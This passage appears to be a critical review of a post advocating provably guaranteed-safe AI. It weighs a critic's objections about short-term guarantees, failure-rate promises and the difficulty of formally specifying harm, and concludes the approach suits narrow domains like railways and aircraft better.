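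Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only "over short periods of time". The post calls this an open question and suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. It also suggests proving only that a simpler backup controller could still recover the system after the next few steps. The braking car shows that relying on a backup can work when a safe fallback is always available. This approach is much less convincing for an AI system that gives advice or writes software, because the harm may appear long after the output and may be irreversible. The looseness results also support Dickson's doubt about longer periods. No tool in the 2026 controller competition could verify the full spacecraft docking task, even though its equations of motion were known.

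They also disagree about how strong the promised guarantees are. Dickson says that advocates promise failure rates of 0%, and that rough estimates would be a more reasonable goal. The post calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance that a part will overheat. It also counts a method as guaranteed if its estimates would become correct after running for long enough. Such a method offers much less than "guaranteed" suggests because, as the post concedes, users can't fully trust any particular estimate from it.

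The objection about specifications is harder to answer. Critics doubt that anyone can define "harm" precisely enough for a proof. According to the post, society should ideally choose the criteria through collective deliberation, and a system could use several candidate specifications at once. That addresses who should choose S, but people who agree that an AI system shouldn't manipulate its users would still have to express this as a condition a program can check. A designer could allow only clearly harmless outputs, a certified safe set S⁻, but for a general-purpose assistant this set might exclude most of the useful answers.

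The objections are weaker for narrow uses such as railways and aircraft, where engineers already have good models and can state many requirements as numbers. The post claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and much of its case for more complex systems depends on the hope that AI will soon help people build the necessary world models. AI might well speed up that work, but people would still need evidence that the finished model leaves out nothing important.
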